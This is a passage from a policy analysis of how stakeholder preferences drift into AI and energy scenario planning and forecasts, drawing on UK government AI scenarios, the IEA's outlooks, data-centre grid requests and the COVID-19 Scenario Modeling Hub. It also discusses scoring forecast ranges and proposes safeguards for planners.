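Anyone who wanted to influence the plan would concentrate on the upper bound, because lowering it by 1 GW cuts the recommended capacity by five-sixths of a gigawatt, while the same change to the lower bound cuts it by only one-sixth. A developer, unlike the finance ministry, would want a higher upper bound. If it persuaded the group to accept an upper bound of 16 GW, the plan would call for building 14 GW.

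Lowering a bound isn't always a sign of drift. If turbine makers had reported that they couldn't supply more than 8 GW by 2030, the ministry would have been right to lower its bound. The finished document might look the same whether evidence or drift led to the change, so a reviewer needs to know when the number changed and what reason the group gave.

### Where preferences enter

| Point of entry | How a preference can enter | What a reviewer would see |
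|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An interested company supplies or edits the data | Figures that outsiders can't reproduce |
| Panel | The organisers invite people with the same employer, funder or outlook | A narrow list of affiliations, or close agreement from the first round |
| Rejected combinations | The group calls an unwelcome future incoherent | Rejections without reasons, or mostly on one side |
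| Bounds | The group trims an extreme that makes a favoured plan look bad | A bound that moved after someone had costed the plans |
| Central scenario | The sponsor's hoped-for future gets a label such as "base" | A central case that departs from the measured trend without explanation |
| Names and tone | The writers give a welcome future an attractive title | Titles that pass judgement, or benefits in more detail than harms |
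| Use | A department tests its plan only in scenarios where the plan works | Missing results for the scenarios most likely to cause trouble |

The inputs are a particular problem for AI because companies have so much control over the evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Meta also submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, then released a substantially different version.

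Both cases would make a careful planner look for a second measurement, though neither proves that a published score was false. Sarma and colleagues note that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than the developers' own. The bias can also be downward, because although a company looking for investors benefits from a high score, one trying to stay below a regulatory threshold for dangerous capability benefits from a low one.

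Reviewers can learn something about a panel from its list of participants. The Government Office for Science names 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on its 2026 scenarios. Only two, from Google DeepMind and IBM, work for companies that develop AI, and most of the others are at universities or think tanks. The list gives little reason to suspect that the industry controlled the result, though it includes nobody from a trade union. Twelve departments contributed to the workshops, including those on both sides of the dispute over data-centre power. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, isn't listed among them, even though unemployment reaches recession levels or worse in two of the five scenarios.

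A list of participants can't show who argued for what, whose objections the authors accepted, or whether the participants formed their views independently. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Yet they thank Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts they assess, for feedback on their report. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, which they cite for the view that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In a small field, excluding everyone with a published position would leave few people who know the subject, so a panel with known disagreements may be the best an organiser can do.

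Drift can also make scenarios too gloomy. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse mattered more to policymakers. Members of the public who discussed the UK's first scenarios found risks easier to imagine than benefits, according to GO-Science's report on those scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). A panel of citizens might therefore make a set of scenarios gloomier, while a panel of developers might make it more optimistic.

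### The UK's changes for balance

GO-Science deliberately excluded any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable" from the UK's first set, developed in 2023. The scenarios assumed no new government policy, and most of the experts thought good outcomes would require some. The office described a positive future separately, as a vision to work towards.

In 2026 it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also renamed the other scenarios and changed some of their scores.

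| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Changes that the office lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1; more on new uses for existing systems |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more on the opportunities of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security falls from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
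| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | The two overlapped |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

The Take-Off scenario became much more dangerous, and the new report warns that AI could cause existential harm if governments don't intervene. But all four of the renamed scenarios lost a title that suggested trouble, so an official who read only the contents page would get a more cheerful impression of AI in 2026 than in 2023.

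Nothing in either edition suggests that ministers or companies pressed for these changes, and there are ordinary reasons for them. A department that tests a rule only against bad scenarios can't easily find out whether the rule would block something useful. Adding a good scenario while keeping the bad ones fixes that.

The merger of Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off may matter more than the addition. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers released highly capable open-source models, and misuse and accidents did serious harm. In Take-Off, notable developers have stopped releasing open models. Open Frontier is the only 2026 scenario in which open models nearly match the best proprietary ones, and it has the lowest capability score. The set therefore no longer includes a future in which nearly anyone can download a model with middling or high capability for its time.

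Part of this gap comes from the scales, since a 1 for 2030 in the new edition still means AI well ahead of 2026's. Open Frontier also includes widespread malicious use. Even so, an official writing rules on the release of model weights would benefit from restoring the missing case. Its removal helps people who favour open release, but that isn't evidence that any of them asked for it. The office's explanation, that two scenarios overlapped, is plausible.

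### The International Energy Agency's restored scenario

The IEA has faced open pressure over its scenarios, so its case is a better test of how far an outsider can identify drift. Its annual World Energy Outlook used to include a Current Policies Scenario, in which governments keep their existing energy policies and add no new ones. The agency dropped it from 2020 onward after campaigners said it understated the growth of renewables, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). In 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives pushed for its return.

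In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the International Energy Agency's modelling of a peak in fossil-fuel demand "total nonsense". He said the United States, which pays 14 per cent of the agency's budget, would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. That November the agency's World Energy Outlook included the Current Policies Scenario for the first time since 2019, as Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) notes. This scenario counts only policies already in place, and in it oil demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts policies that governments have proposed in detail, demand peaks at 102 million by 2030.

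People disagree about why the IEA brought the scenario back. According to The Irish Times, the agency denied that it was responding to American pressure. It said the outlook had become more uncertain and its member governments were interested in seeing several scenarios. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 Outlook, reports that the scenario returned "after pressure from the Trump administration". The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that welcomed the change, claims that Wright forced it. *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* (Beer, 2025) quotes Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, who opposed the change, as saying that Trump had pressed the agency to revive a "zombie scenario".

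Supporters and opponents blame the same pressure, but their agreement is weak evidence because both had a reason to blame it. The institute could credit Wright with a victory, and Hare could discredit the scenario. Inside Climate News' *International Energy Report Projects a Slower Transition to Renewables* reports that the agency didn't reply when asked whether pressure had affected its decision. Wright's threat and the American share of the budget make some influence plausible. However, the House committee had been asking for the scenario before Wright took office, and governments' weakening commitment to climate policy was a good technical reason to include it.

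The IEA removed the scenario after lobbying from one side and restored it after lobbying from the other, but a planner can judge the scenario without settling the IEA's motives. The removal was worse for planners because it left them without a published case in which oil demand kept growing, while the restoration took nothing away. NCEA's *the return of realism in global oil forecasts* calls the restored scenario a more realistic baseline than projections built on governments' aspirations. But the scenario assumes that no government will adopt a new energy policy for 25 years, so it is more convincing as a bound than as a central case.

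The scenario differs from Stated Policies in more than which policies it counts, although its name suggests otherwise. Tim Gould, the agency's chief economist, explained on a podcast from the Center on Global Energy Policy that technology also spreads more slowly in it by design. In the scenario, for example, a lack of public chargers outside China and Europe largely limits electric cars to people who can charge at home. A minister would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole gap between 102 and 113 million barrels to weaker policy, because part of it reflects more pessimistic assumptions about technology.

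Gould's interviewer said he had thought of Stated Policies as the baseline and asked which scenario looked closer to the world today. Gould gave what he called "a very safe answer", that having several scenarios helps people discuss energy using data. He had said earlier that the agency was in a sense "delegating that choice to the reader". The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) likewise states that none of its scenarios is a forecast.

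Readers quickly chose different scenarios from the same document. The Irish Times' headline said that oil and gas demand would rise for 25 years unless the world changed course, while Carbon Brief's said that fossil-fuel use would peak before 2030 unless governments abandoned their stated policies. Both headlines were accurate. By leaving the scenarios unranked, the agency avoided choosing between them, but it let each audience pick the one it found more useful.

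The 2026 Outlook kept the same three main scenarios, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that they changed little despite that year's energy crisis. The agency also added a case in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis and oil and gas decline faster. It would have had little reason to add this case if it had simply been moving toward what Washington wanted.

### Grid requests as evidence of demand

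Future users of a power grid report their own demand, which gives energy planners a source of drift that most AI forecasters don't have. Texas had about 474 GW of requests to connect to its grid, mostly from data centres, and ordered audits in August 2026. Even if only half of the requested power were for data centres, and those sites ran at half load, they would draw about 119 GW, more than the 108 GW average that the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030 in its Base Case.

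Even honest requests can add up to more than developers will build. A developer that wants one site may apply in three places and build wherever it gets a connection first. As long as applying is cheap, it has reason to ask for too much, because asking for too little could lose it a customer. Ofgem's projection of 20 GW for Britain has the same weakness, because it relies on what customers say they will want.

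A planner therefore has to discount the requests, and preferences can influence the discounts too. Suppose a country has 100 GW of requests, and the planner finds that 60 GW are duplicates. She expects developers to build half of the remaining 40 GW, and the finished sites to draw 60 per cent of the power they asked for. Peak demand is then 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 GW. If she expects developers to build only a third, it is 8 GW. Neither fraction looks unreasonable, but choosing one third lowers the upper bound, as the finance ministry wanted. A network company that earns a return on every line it builds would presumably prefer one half.

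Past requests can narrow the choice. The planner could take every application from five years ago and calculate what share of the requested power is now connected and in use. That share may be out of date if AI developers behave differently from earlier applicants, but it gives everyone the same starting point.

She can also discount projects differently depending on their stage. If 10 GW of the 40 has planning consent, and she expects developers to build 80 per cent of that but only 10 per cent of the rest, her estimate is 11 GW. Computer Weekly did something similar when it estimated British capacity in 2030 from the planning status of known projects. This method is harder to skew than a single percentage because an outsider can check which projects have consent. Large deposits on each request would also help, because they would give developers a reason to drop the requests they don't mean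 to use.

### Drift in single forecasts

Single forecasts are also prone to drift toward what stakeholders want. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecasts with actual traffic for 210 rail and road projects in 14 countries. Passenger forecasts were too high for nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106 per cent. A line with that average error carried about half the passengers forecast. For half of the road projects, traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 per cent.

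Lack of skill alone would produce errors in both directions, so the one-sided errors in the rail forecasts suggest another cause. Promoters may have inflated their forecasts to win funding. But the same pattern could arise even if every forecaster were honest, because governments tend to build the lines with the highest forecasts, which are more likely to be overestimates. A government that asked five regions to forecast their data-centre demand and then supported the region with the highest forecast would also risk choosing an overestimate.

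Each rail forecast was a single number that anyone could later compare with actual traffic, so the bias could be discovered, but only after the money had been spent. Making a forecast easy to check prevents drift only if someone is going to check it and the forecaster cares about the result.

Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict, as Moore's Law did. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They also warn that a forecast can prompt regulation that changes the course of AI development in unintended ways.

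This makes bias harder to measure. Suppose a country would need 3 GW for data centres if the government published nothing, and each gigawatt in the official forecast leads developers to add half a gigawatt. Demand is then

3 + 0.5 × forecast.

A forecast of 6 GW would be right, because demand would then be 3 + 3 = 6 GW. If officials who want more investment published a forecast of 8 GW instead, demand would be 7 GW. An evaluator would find an error of 1 GW, although the officials had raised the forecast by 2 GW, and might conclude that the forecast was fairly accurate.

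A forecast can also reduce the demand it predicts. If each gigawatt in the forecast deterred half a gigawatt of demand, perhaps because local people organised against new sites, demand might be 9 − 0.5 × forecast. The accurate figure would again be 6 GW, but a forecast of 8 would produce demand of 5 and an error of 3. Comparing the forecast with actual demand would then make the officials look worse at forecasting than they were. Anyone who evaluates a government forecast therefore has to ask what people did because of it.

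A small change to a probability distribution can hide drift. The ministry's advisers gave 12 GW a 20 per cent chance, and given its costs, the ministry should build 12 GW if that chance is above one in six. An adviser who preferred a smaller programme could lower the estimate to 15 per cent, which would cut the recommended capacity from 12 GW to 6 GW. A critic would need the results of about 200 comparable forecasts to show that 15 per cent was too low and 20 per cent was right. If 20 per cent was right, the change would raise the expected cost only from 5.4 to 6.6, but it would leave the ministry exposed to a loss of 30.

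Of the three forms, scenarios without probabilities make drift easiest to hide. They involve more choices than a forecast, and later events can't show that most of those choices were wrong. But they state causes, so a critic can object to an assumption about chips or planning law before construction starts. With only a figure of 6 GW, a critic has nothing to challenge until 2030. For quantities that officials can measure every year, a forecast with a published record of its errors protects better against drift. For a one-off commitment whose benefits come years later, that check comes too late to help, and a reviewer has to depend on how well the scenario builders recorded their choices.

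### Safeguards at each point

The bounds need the most protection because they affect the plan most directly. The ministry should fix and publish them before anyone costs the options. The finance ministry has less reason to dispute a 12 GW bound when it doesn't yet know how much that bound would cost it. Fixed bounds can become outdated, so the ministry should be able to reopen them. It could require new evidence for any change and publish the recommended capacity under both the old and new bounds. Anyone could then see that lowering the bound from 12 to 8 GW took 3.3 GW out of the plan.

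Scenario builders should publish each combination they reject, with a reason, and say whether they consider it impossible, unlikely or merely less interesting. Engineers could then dispute a claim that a combination is impossible, and a department could ask for a "less interesting" one to be restored if it was relevant to its work. The list would be short, since even the UK's first set started from only 32 combinations.

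To protect the inputs and the panel, contributors should disclose who pays them, what data they supplied and whether they could alter or withhold any of it. They should do this before others contribute, because, as the FrontierMath case showed, disclosure on the day of a result is too late for people who have already contributed. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, so a planner who learns that a developer supplied the demand figures still has to find other figures or widen the range.

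An outside team can argue for the cases the builders excluded. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing for influential AI forecasting models, comparable to the scrutiny that climate and economic models receive. They propose spreading the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partners so that it doesn't depend on one institution. For a scenario set, the team should have the right to add at least one case to the stress tests, because the builders could otherwise ignore its arguments.

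That right needs a limit, because if the team could raise the upper bound to 20 GW simply by imagining such a future, the ministry would build 17.3 GW under the regret rule. To raise the bound, the team should have to explain where the chips, power and customers would come from, just as anyone proposing a lower bound should have to explain what would stop demand. The team's funding should also come from outside the department whose plan is being tested.

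A change log helps protect later editions from drifting toward what stakeholders want. Readers can use the UK's log to trace the softer titles and the merged scenario, although one of the log's scores doesn't match the narrative. The log would be more useful if it also listed dropped scenarios, because readers now have to compare two long documents to notice that the scenario with highly capable open models is gone.

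Officials should also keep the future they want separate from the futures they consider plausible. The office did this in 2023 by putting its positive vision outside the five scenarios. In 2026 it asked users which scenario is best for the UK and how their work could bring it about. That question is sensible once the scenarios are final, but asking it during drafting would encourage people to make the best one look likely. Britain's 6 GW figure blurs the same distinction because it has been both a forecast of need and a target.

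Names and tone are harder to check because no title is completely neutral. Letters, like the Bank of England's Scenarios A, B and C, avoid the problem but are hard to remember. The builders could instead ask a few people who haven't read the scenarios to rank the titles from most to least welcome. If the ranking matched the sponsor's known preferences better than it matched the contents, the builders could choose different titles.

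Users make the last choice, which is what scenarios to test their plans against, and the people who build the scenarios can't control it. A finance ministry or an auditor can control it by refusing to approve a plan until it has seen a result for every scenario. A department could still argue that a scenario doesn't apply to it, but it would have to present that argument alongside the result.

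## Evidence on whether scenarios contain the outcome and help their users

Testing a plan against every scenario gives a finance ministry little protection if the scenarios are poor. The ministry can judge a set of scenarios by whether the outcome fell between the bounds, how far apart the bounds were, and whether the set helped anyone make a better decision. Publishers tend to emphasise the first criterion, which is the easiest to satisfy.

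### What counts as success

Suppose the energy ministry's advisers fear being wrong, so they say demand in 2030 will be between 1 and 40 GW. They will almost certainly be right. But if an idle gigawatt costs 1 and a missing gigawatt costs 5, the ministry would build 33.5 GW under the minimax-regret rule, and 32.5 GW could stand idle. With bounds of 4 and 12 GW, it would build 10.7 GW, and its largest regret would fall from 32.5 to 6.7. The wider range protects the advisers from criticism, but the country may have to pay for much more idle capacity.

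Forecasters have a standard way to penalise this. If a range is supposed to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, its score is

(upper bound − lower bound) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

Lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted chance of a miss, which is 0.2 here, so the multiplier is 10. With this multiplier, advisers get the best average score by stating the range they actually believe has an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, with equal chances of a miss on either side.

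| Range given | Score if demand is 6 GW | Score if demand is 8 GW | Score if demand is 12 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 GW | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 4 to 12 GW | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 to 7 GW | 2 | 12 | 52 |

The widest range contains the outcome in all three cases, but it scores worse than the 4 to 12 GW range in each. The narrowest range scores best if demand is 6 GW and very badly if demand is 12 GW.

Bounded scenarios normally come without a stated probability, so nobody can score them this way. Scenario writers could fix that by saying roughly how often they expect outcomes to fall outside their bounds. Even then, one outcome would say little about whether the bounds were set correctly. If ten separate 80 per cent ranges all contained their outcomes, the ranges might be too wide, but correctly calibrated ranges would also contain all ten about one time in nine.

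A set of scenarios that bounds several factors is also harder to get right than it looks. If each of six factors has a 90 per cent chance of staying within its bounds, and the factors are independent, the chance that all six do is only 53 per cent. One factor falling out of range therefore does not show that the whole set was carelessly made.

A scenario can also match the outcome by accident. If a scenario predicted 12 GW of demand from a boom in use, but demand reached 12 GW because chips improved slowly, the total would be right and the cause wrong. The ministry would have enough power, but it might have trained workers for a boom that didn't happen.

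### The AI scenario sets so far

The UK's first set of scenarios, which GO-Science developed in 2023, covered a wide range of AI capability for 2030. At the low end, AI was limited to "call and response" with human oversight and improved only gradually. At the high end, an initial form of AGI could set its own goals and act in the physical world without human input.

AI Disappoints, the scenario with the least capable AI, is already out of date in several respects. Its 2030 systems struggle with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science described current systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields, and METR's time horizon for software tasks had reached 12 hours. The scenario also includes an "AI bust" in 2025, when investors pull out so quickly that they cause a brief financial crisis.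 Instead, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Slow Burn, which replaced AI Disappoints, has a milder market correction in 2028.

The part of AI Disappoints in which developers have trouble making systems accurate was closer to what happened. The 2026 report still lists errors and made-up answers as a difficult problem, but they did not hold back capability or investment as they do in the scenario.

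The 2026 revision moved both ends of the range upwards, so that AI automates many digital tasks even at the low end. In 2023 the office treated rapidly self-improving AI as a "wildcard", which it thought possible but unlikely by 2030 and kept outside the five scenarios. Something close to it now causes the Take-Off scenario.

A range for 2030 should usually narrow as 2030 approaches, because planners learn more and there is less time for things to change. This range instead shifted upward, which suggests that the original was set too low. The systems of 2026 still fall within the 2023 bounds, but those bounds ran from chatbots to AGI, so almost any outcome would have fallen within them.

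The scores don't show all of the shift, because each edition has its own scales. In the earlier scenario, AI Disappoints, most jobs are unaffected by AI. Many office workers in the later one, Slow Burn, manage several AI agents throughout the day, yet the office lowered the adoption score from 2 to 1.

The OECD's stalled case can be tested more exactly because it assumes that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate levels off at about 4 hours. Two days after Hobbs and colleagues published it, Claude Opus 4.6 came out and could complete tasks three times as long at that success rate.

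The comparison needs a correction because METR had since changed its tasks. Hobbs and colleagues doubled a starting horizon of 137 minutes. According to METR's January 2026 table, the same leading model of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks. Doubling that gives about 7 hours, still well below 12.

The result is similar at a higher success rate of 80 per cent. GPT-5 could complete 26-minute tasks at that rate, so if progress had stalled at double that level, the horizon would be 52 minutes. By May 2026 the best horizon at that rate was 3 hours 6 minutes, more than three times as long. The change of tasks probably accounts for some of that gap too, but not most of it.

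In software, then, AI progress passed the level in the stalled scenario more than four years before the date the scenario describes. Progress in mathematics has probably passed it too. The scenario has AI managing some university-level mathematics, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Physical skills are improving more slowly. The distance a car could drive itself without help was doubling only every 20 months. On that trend, driving wouldn't reach the scenario's level until about mid-2027, so a transport ministry could still use that part of the scenario.

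Hobbs and colleagues wrote the stall scenario on evidence up to October 2025, when progress might have stopped, and they listed reasons to doubt that it would. Including it was therefore not necessarily a mistake. Ruling out a scenario is informative, but it would be a mistake to keep using the stall as the lower bound for software after events had ruled it out.

CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has a comparable low case, Plateau, in which models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026 and American investment stalls. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to increase capital spending by 77 per cent that year, so the scenario is wrong at least about the direction of investment.

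All three low cases therefore underestimated AI or the money behind it. Their builders worked from much of the same evidence and some of the same trends, so these are not three independent failures. They also don't show that every low bound is too low. The IEA had to reduce its highest near-term path for electricity use in 2026 because the supply of chips and equipment limited construction. Greater AI capability alone therefore doesn't justify raising the lower bound for power demand.

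These early checks can show that a range has failed, but they can't confirm that it will hold. AI systems rarely lose abilities once developers have them, so a floor for 2030 can fail in 2026. A capability that is inside the range now could still exceed the ceiling by 2030.

### How forecasts did over the same period

Some forecasts were precise enough to check in 2026. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 14 per cent on a hard coding benchmark that year, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the benchmark's problems. The comparison is rough because that set may not represent the whole benchmark.

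The panel's other forecast, which is easier to compare with results, was a median of 3 hours 24 minutes for the best 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026. The horizon reached in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, already 91 per cent of that, with seven months to go. If it doubled in those seven months, as on METR's long-run trend, it would end the year at about 6 hours. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

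*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Although it is a scenario, it gives dates and quantities, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade it. They first estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, then revised this to "more like 75%". If either pace had continued, an event it placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would have happened after 43 to 49 months, between late 2028 and spring 2029.

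Two of the people who wrote the scenario gave these grades, so they had a reason to be generous, although 65 per cent isn't a flattering grade. The grade also depends on what the grader measures. By late 2026, for example, the same group judged that AI's effect on the speed of research was ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

The panel predicted slower progress than occurred and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress, so a planner who used both as bounds would have had a range that contained the outcome. Averaging them might also have worked, but only by luck, since nobody knew in advance that the errors would be in opposite directions. The forecasts were more useful than the scenario sets in one respect, because their errors could be measured within a year, while nobody can calculate a comparable error for Slow Burn. The panel can use its measured error to improve its next forecast.

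### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

AI planners have only a few scenario sets to judge, all for dates that haven't arrived. Epidemiologists have a much longer record. In December 2020, American researchers and public health agencies set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to project the pandemic months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the hub's projections with what happened.

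The hub completed 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 and published 14 of them. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor with two values of another. For example, vaccination might reach 70 or 80 per cent of people, and a new variant might spread easily or less easily. Between four and nine teams ran their own models on each scenario and gave probabilities for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The hub combined the results in a way that kept the disagreement between teams, although it later trimmed the most extreme values.

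Unlike a single forecast or scenarios without probabilities, this design lets an evaluator check separately whether the assumptions were right and whether the models would have been right if the assumptions had held.

The 14 published rounds had 28 uncertain factors in total. The researchers lacked data to check nine of them, such as restrictions on daily life. For 14 of the other 19, or 74 per cent, the actual value fell between the two assumed values. AI scenarios would probably have a higher share of factors that nobody can check, because "global cooperation" is harder to measure than vaccination.

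New variants were the biggest problem for the scenarios. In half of the published rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection (median 16 weeks). Teams also needed about five weeks to publish results after the scenarios were settled. Omicron arrived before the hub could release its tenth round, and the hub then cancelled it.

From the thirteenth round on, the hub always included a factor for variants that escape immunity, and it later replaced individual variants with broad categories. None of these last four rounds became invalid. The scenarios may have improved, but part of this success may also have come from using broad categories, which are harder to contradict. The researchers couldn't check the immune-escape factor against data.

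Howerton and colleagues evaluated the projections themselves using only the scenarios closest to reality, and they excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. This left 31 per cent of the material.

| | Share of outcomes inside the 95 per cent range: combined projection | Median individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

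The combined ranges missed about one outcome in five when they should have missed one in twenty, but a typical single model's ranges missed more than half. Each team had been much too confident about its own model, and pooling different models corrected most of that. This is a good reason for an energy ministry to get power projections from several groups and keep the full spread instead of averaging them.

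These figures overstate the hub's performance because the evaluators chose the scenarios with hindsight. A state health department in 2021 couldn't have known which of the four to use. It could have planned for the whole range across the four scenarios, which would have contained more outcomes but been wider.

Howerton and colleagues also used a score that penalises wide ranges, so the hub couldn't score well just by being vague. The hub scored 39 to 58 per cent better, depending on the outcome, than a simple model that assumed current levels would continue. It scored worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, by 41 per cent for hospital admissions and 104 per cent for deaths. Those forecasts had newer data for most of the period, so the gap reflects the benefit of recent information more than a weakness in the scenarios.

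The hub was weakest at turning points. Its central projection was right about whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But it identified only 24 per cent of actual increases, which hospitals most need to know about. For 18 of 42 combinations of round and outcome, the best projections did not come from the scenarios closest to reality, so some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons.

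Scenarios for a disease with weekly data lasted about five months, so expectations for AI scenarios that look four years ahead should be modest. The comparison is inexact because a virus can change in weeks, whereas AI growth depends partly on power stations, which take much longer to build. But AI planners also have far fewer past scenarios to learn from. The hub ran 16 rounds in under two years, while the UK has published two sets of AI scenarios.

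### Whether scenarios help people decide

Inaccurate scenarios can still be useful. The hub's sixth and seventh rounds were among its worst, missing both the timing and the size of the wave caused by the Delta variant, but they did show that a resurgence was likely. A hospital that prepared for a resurgence could have benefited even though the numbers were wrong.

Scenarios can also help when their projections are all wrong by the same proportion. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions without a vaccine campaign and 80,000 with one, and the true figures would be 150,000 and 120,000. Both projections are too low, but they correctly show the campaign preventing a fifth of admissions. The hub's fourteenth and fifteenth rounds compared scenarios with different booster campaigns, and according to Howerton and colleagues, these rounds directly informed the decision to recommend new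 boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

This is the clearest case of a scenario set affecting a government decision, but it doesn't show that the scenarios improved the decision, and Howerton and colleagues did not try to measure that. Many of them had worked on the hub, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

The evidence for AI scenarios is thinner. The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the four OECD trajectories contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Both claims show that people read the scenarios. The office's case study of the health department doesn't name a policy that changed.

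GO-Science came closer to measuring an effect in 2023, when it had 32 members of the public discuss the first set of scenarios. Participants ranked safety, capability, use and constraints by importance before reading the scenarios, then reconsidered the ranking. They put safety first. There was no second group that read something else, so nobody can tell whether the scenarios or the two workshops on AI shaped their views. The organisers had also told participants that the scenarios were deliberately weighted towards risks.

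A government could run a better test fairly cheaply. Suppose 40 councils have to decide how many AI licences to buy for three years. The government could randomly assign half of them to receive a probability distribution of future AI use and the other half to receive three scenarios, and have every council record its decision before and after reading. Three years later, it could calculate the average regret in each group. This would show whether the scenarios changed decisions and whether the changes saved money. It wouldn't show whether scenarios help with a single huge decision like a national grid plan, because that decision is made only once.

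Each detail added to a scenario lowers its probability but can make it more convincing. This may mislead users, though the harm is harder to measure than to explain. Many readers would find a need for 12 GW in 2030 more believable if the scenario added that hospitals and banks had moved their work to AI after a breakthrough in 2028, because the story supplies a cause and events they can picture. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed claim more likely than a simpler claim it includes.

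Reading several detailed stories one after another could make the problem worse. An official who judged each of the five UK scenarios on its own might give them chances of 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 per cent. Each figure could seem reasonable, but they add up to 150 per cent and leave no room for futures outside the set. The scenarios aren't strictly exclusive, since the office expects the real future to mix elements of several.

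A workshop can check whether the narratives alone are swaying people by having them divide 100 points among clearly separated outcomes, including "none of these", before and after they read the narratives. If the points for one scenario jump although the reading contained no new evidence, the story itself has probably persuaded them. The shares can still be inaccurate even though they add up to 100.

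### Scenarios that readers took for forecasts

*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a paper on outbreak response, treats distinguishing forecasts from scenarios as necessary for using models well. The difference is easy to miss when someone quotes a number without the report it came from.

Each of the hub's 95 per cent ranges was meant to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome if events matched the scenario. A reader who overlooked this condition would think the range allowed for a new variant, which it didn't. An energy planner who gives a 90 per cent range for power demand within a slow-adoption scenario should expect the same misreading and print the condition next to the range.

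Climate research shows that readers looking for a forecast can pick an extreme scenario as well as the middle one. RCP8.5, a pathway with very high greenhouse-gas emissions, was designed to represent the upper end of a range. But many later studies and news reports described it as "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected result of doing nothing. A coastal planner could sensibly test a sea wall against RCP8.5, but would overstate the expected damage by treating it as the likely future.

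The label probably mattered more there than the position in the range. If so, scenario writers will prevent more mistakes by avoiding names like "baseline" or "progress continues" for cases they don't consider most likely than by using four scenarios instead of five. The Government Office for Science also cautions that its scenarios with more capable AI aren't a simple extrapolation of any one benchmark, but the caution is in a list of limitations, where someone who saw only the summary table would miss it.

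The title of *AI 2027* misled people because it gave the forecasters' most likely year rather than their later medians. An invented distribution shows how the most likely year and the median can differ.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

In the forecast, no year is more likely for AGI than 2027, but the median is 2030, and the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027 is 80 per cent. A government that read the title as a deadline might rush measures that needed more time. If AGI hadn't arrived by the start of 2028, the same government might wrongly conclude that the forecasters had been refuted and that it could stop preparing. A story has to happen on some date, so its writers can't avoid this problem entirely, but they can put the median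 and the chance for each year on the first page.

### When to revise a set

The hub revised its scenarios every few weeks or months and changed their topics as the questions changed. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, 11 of its first 16 rounds included vaccination, while new variants and fading immunity became more important later. In June 2023 the hub released a larger round with six scenarios that ran two years ahead.

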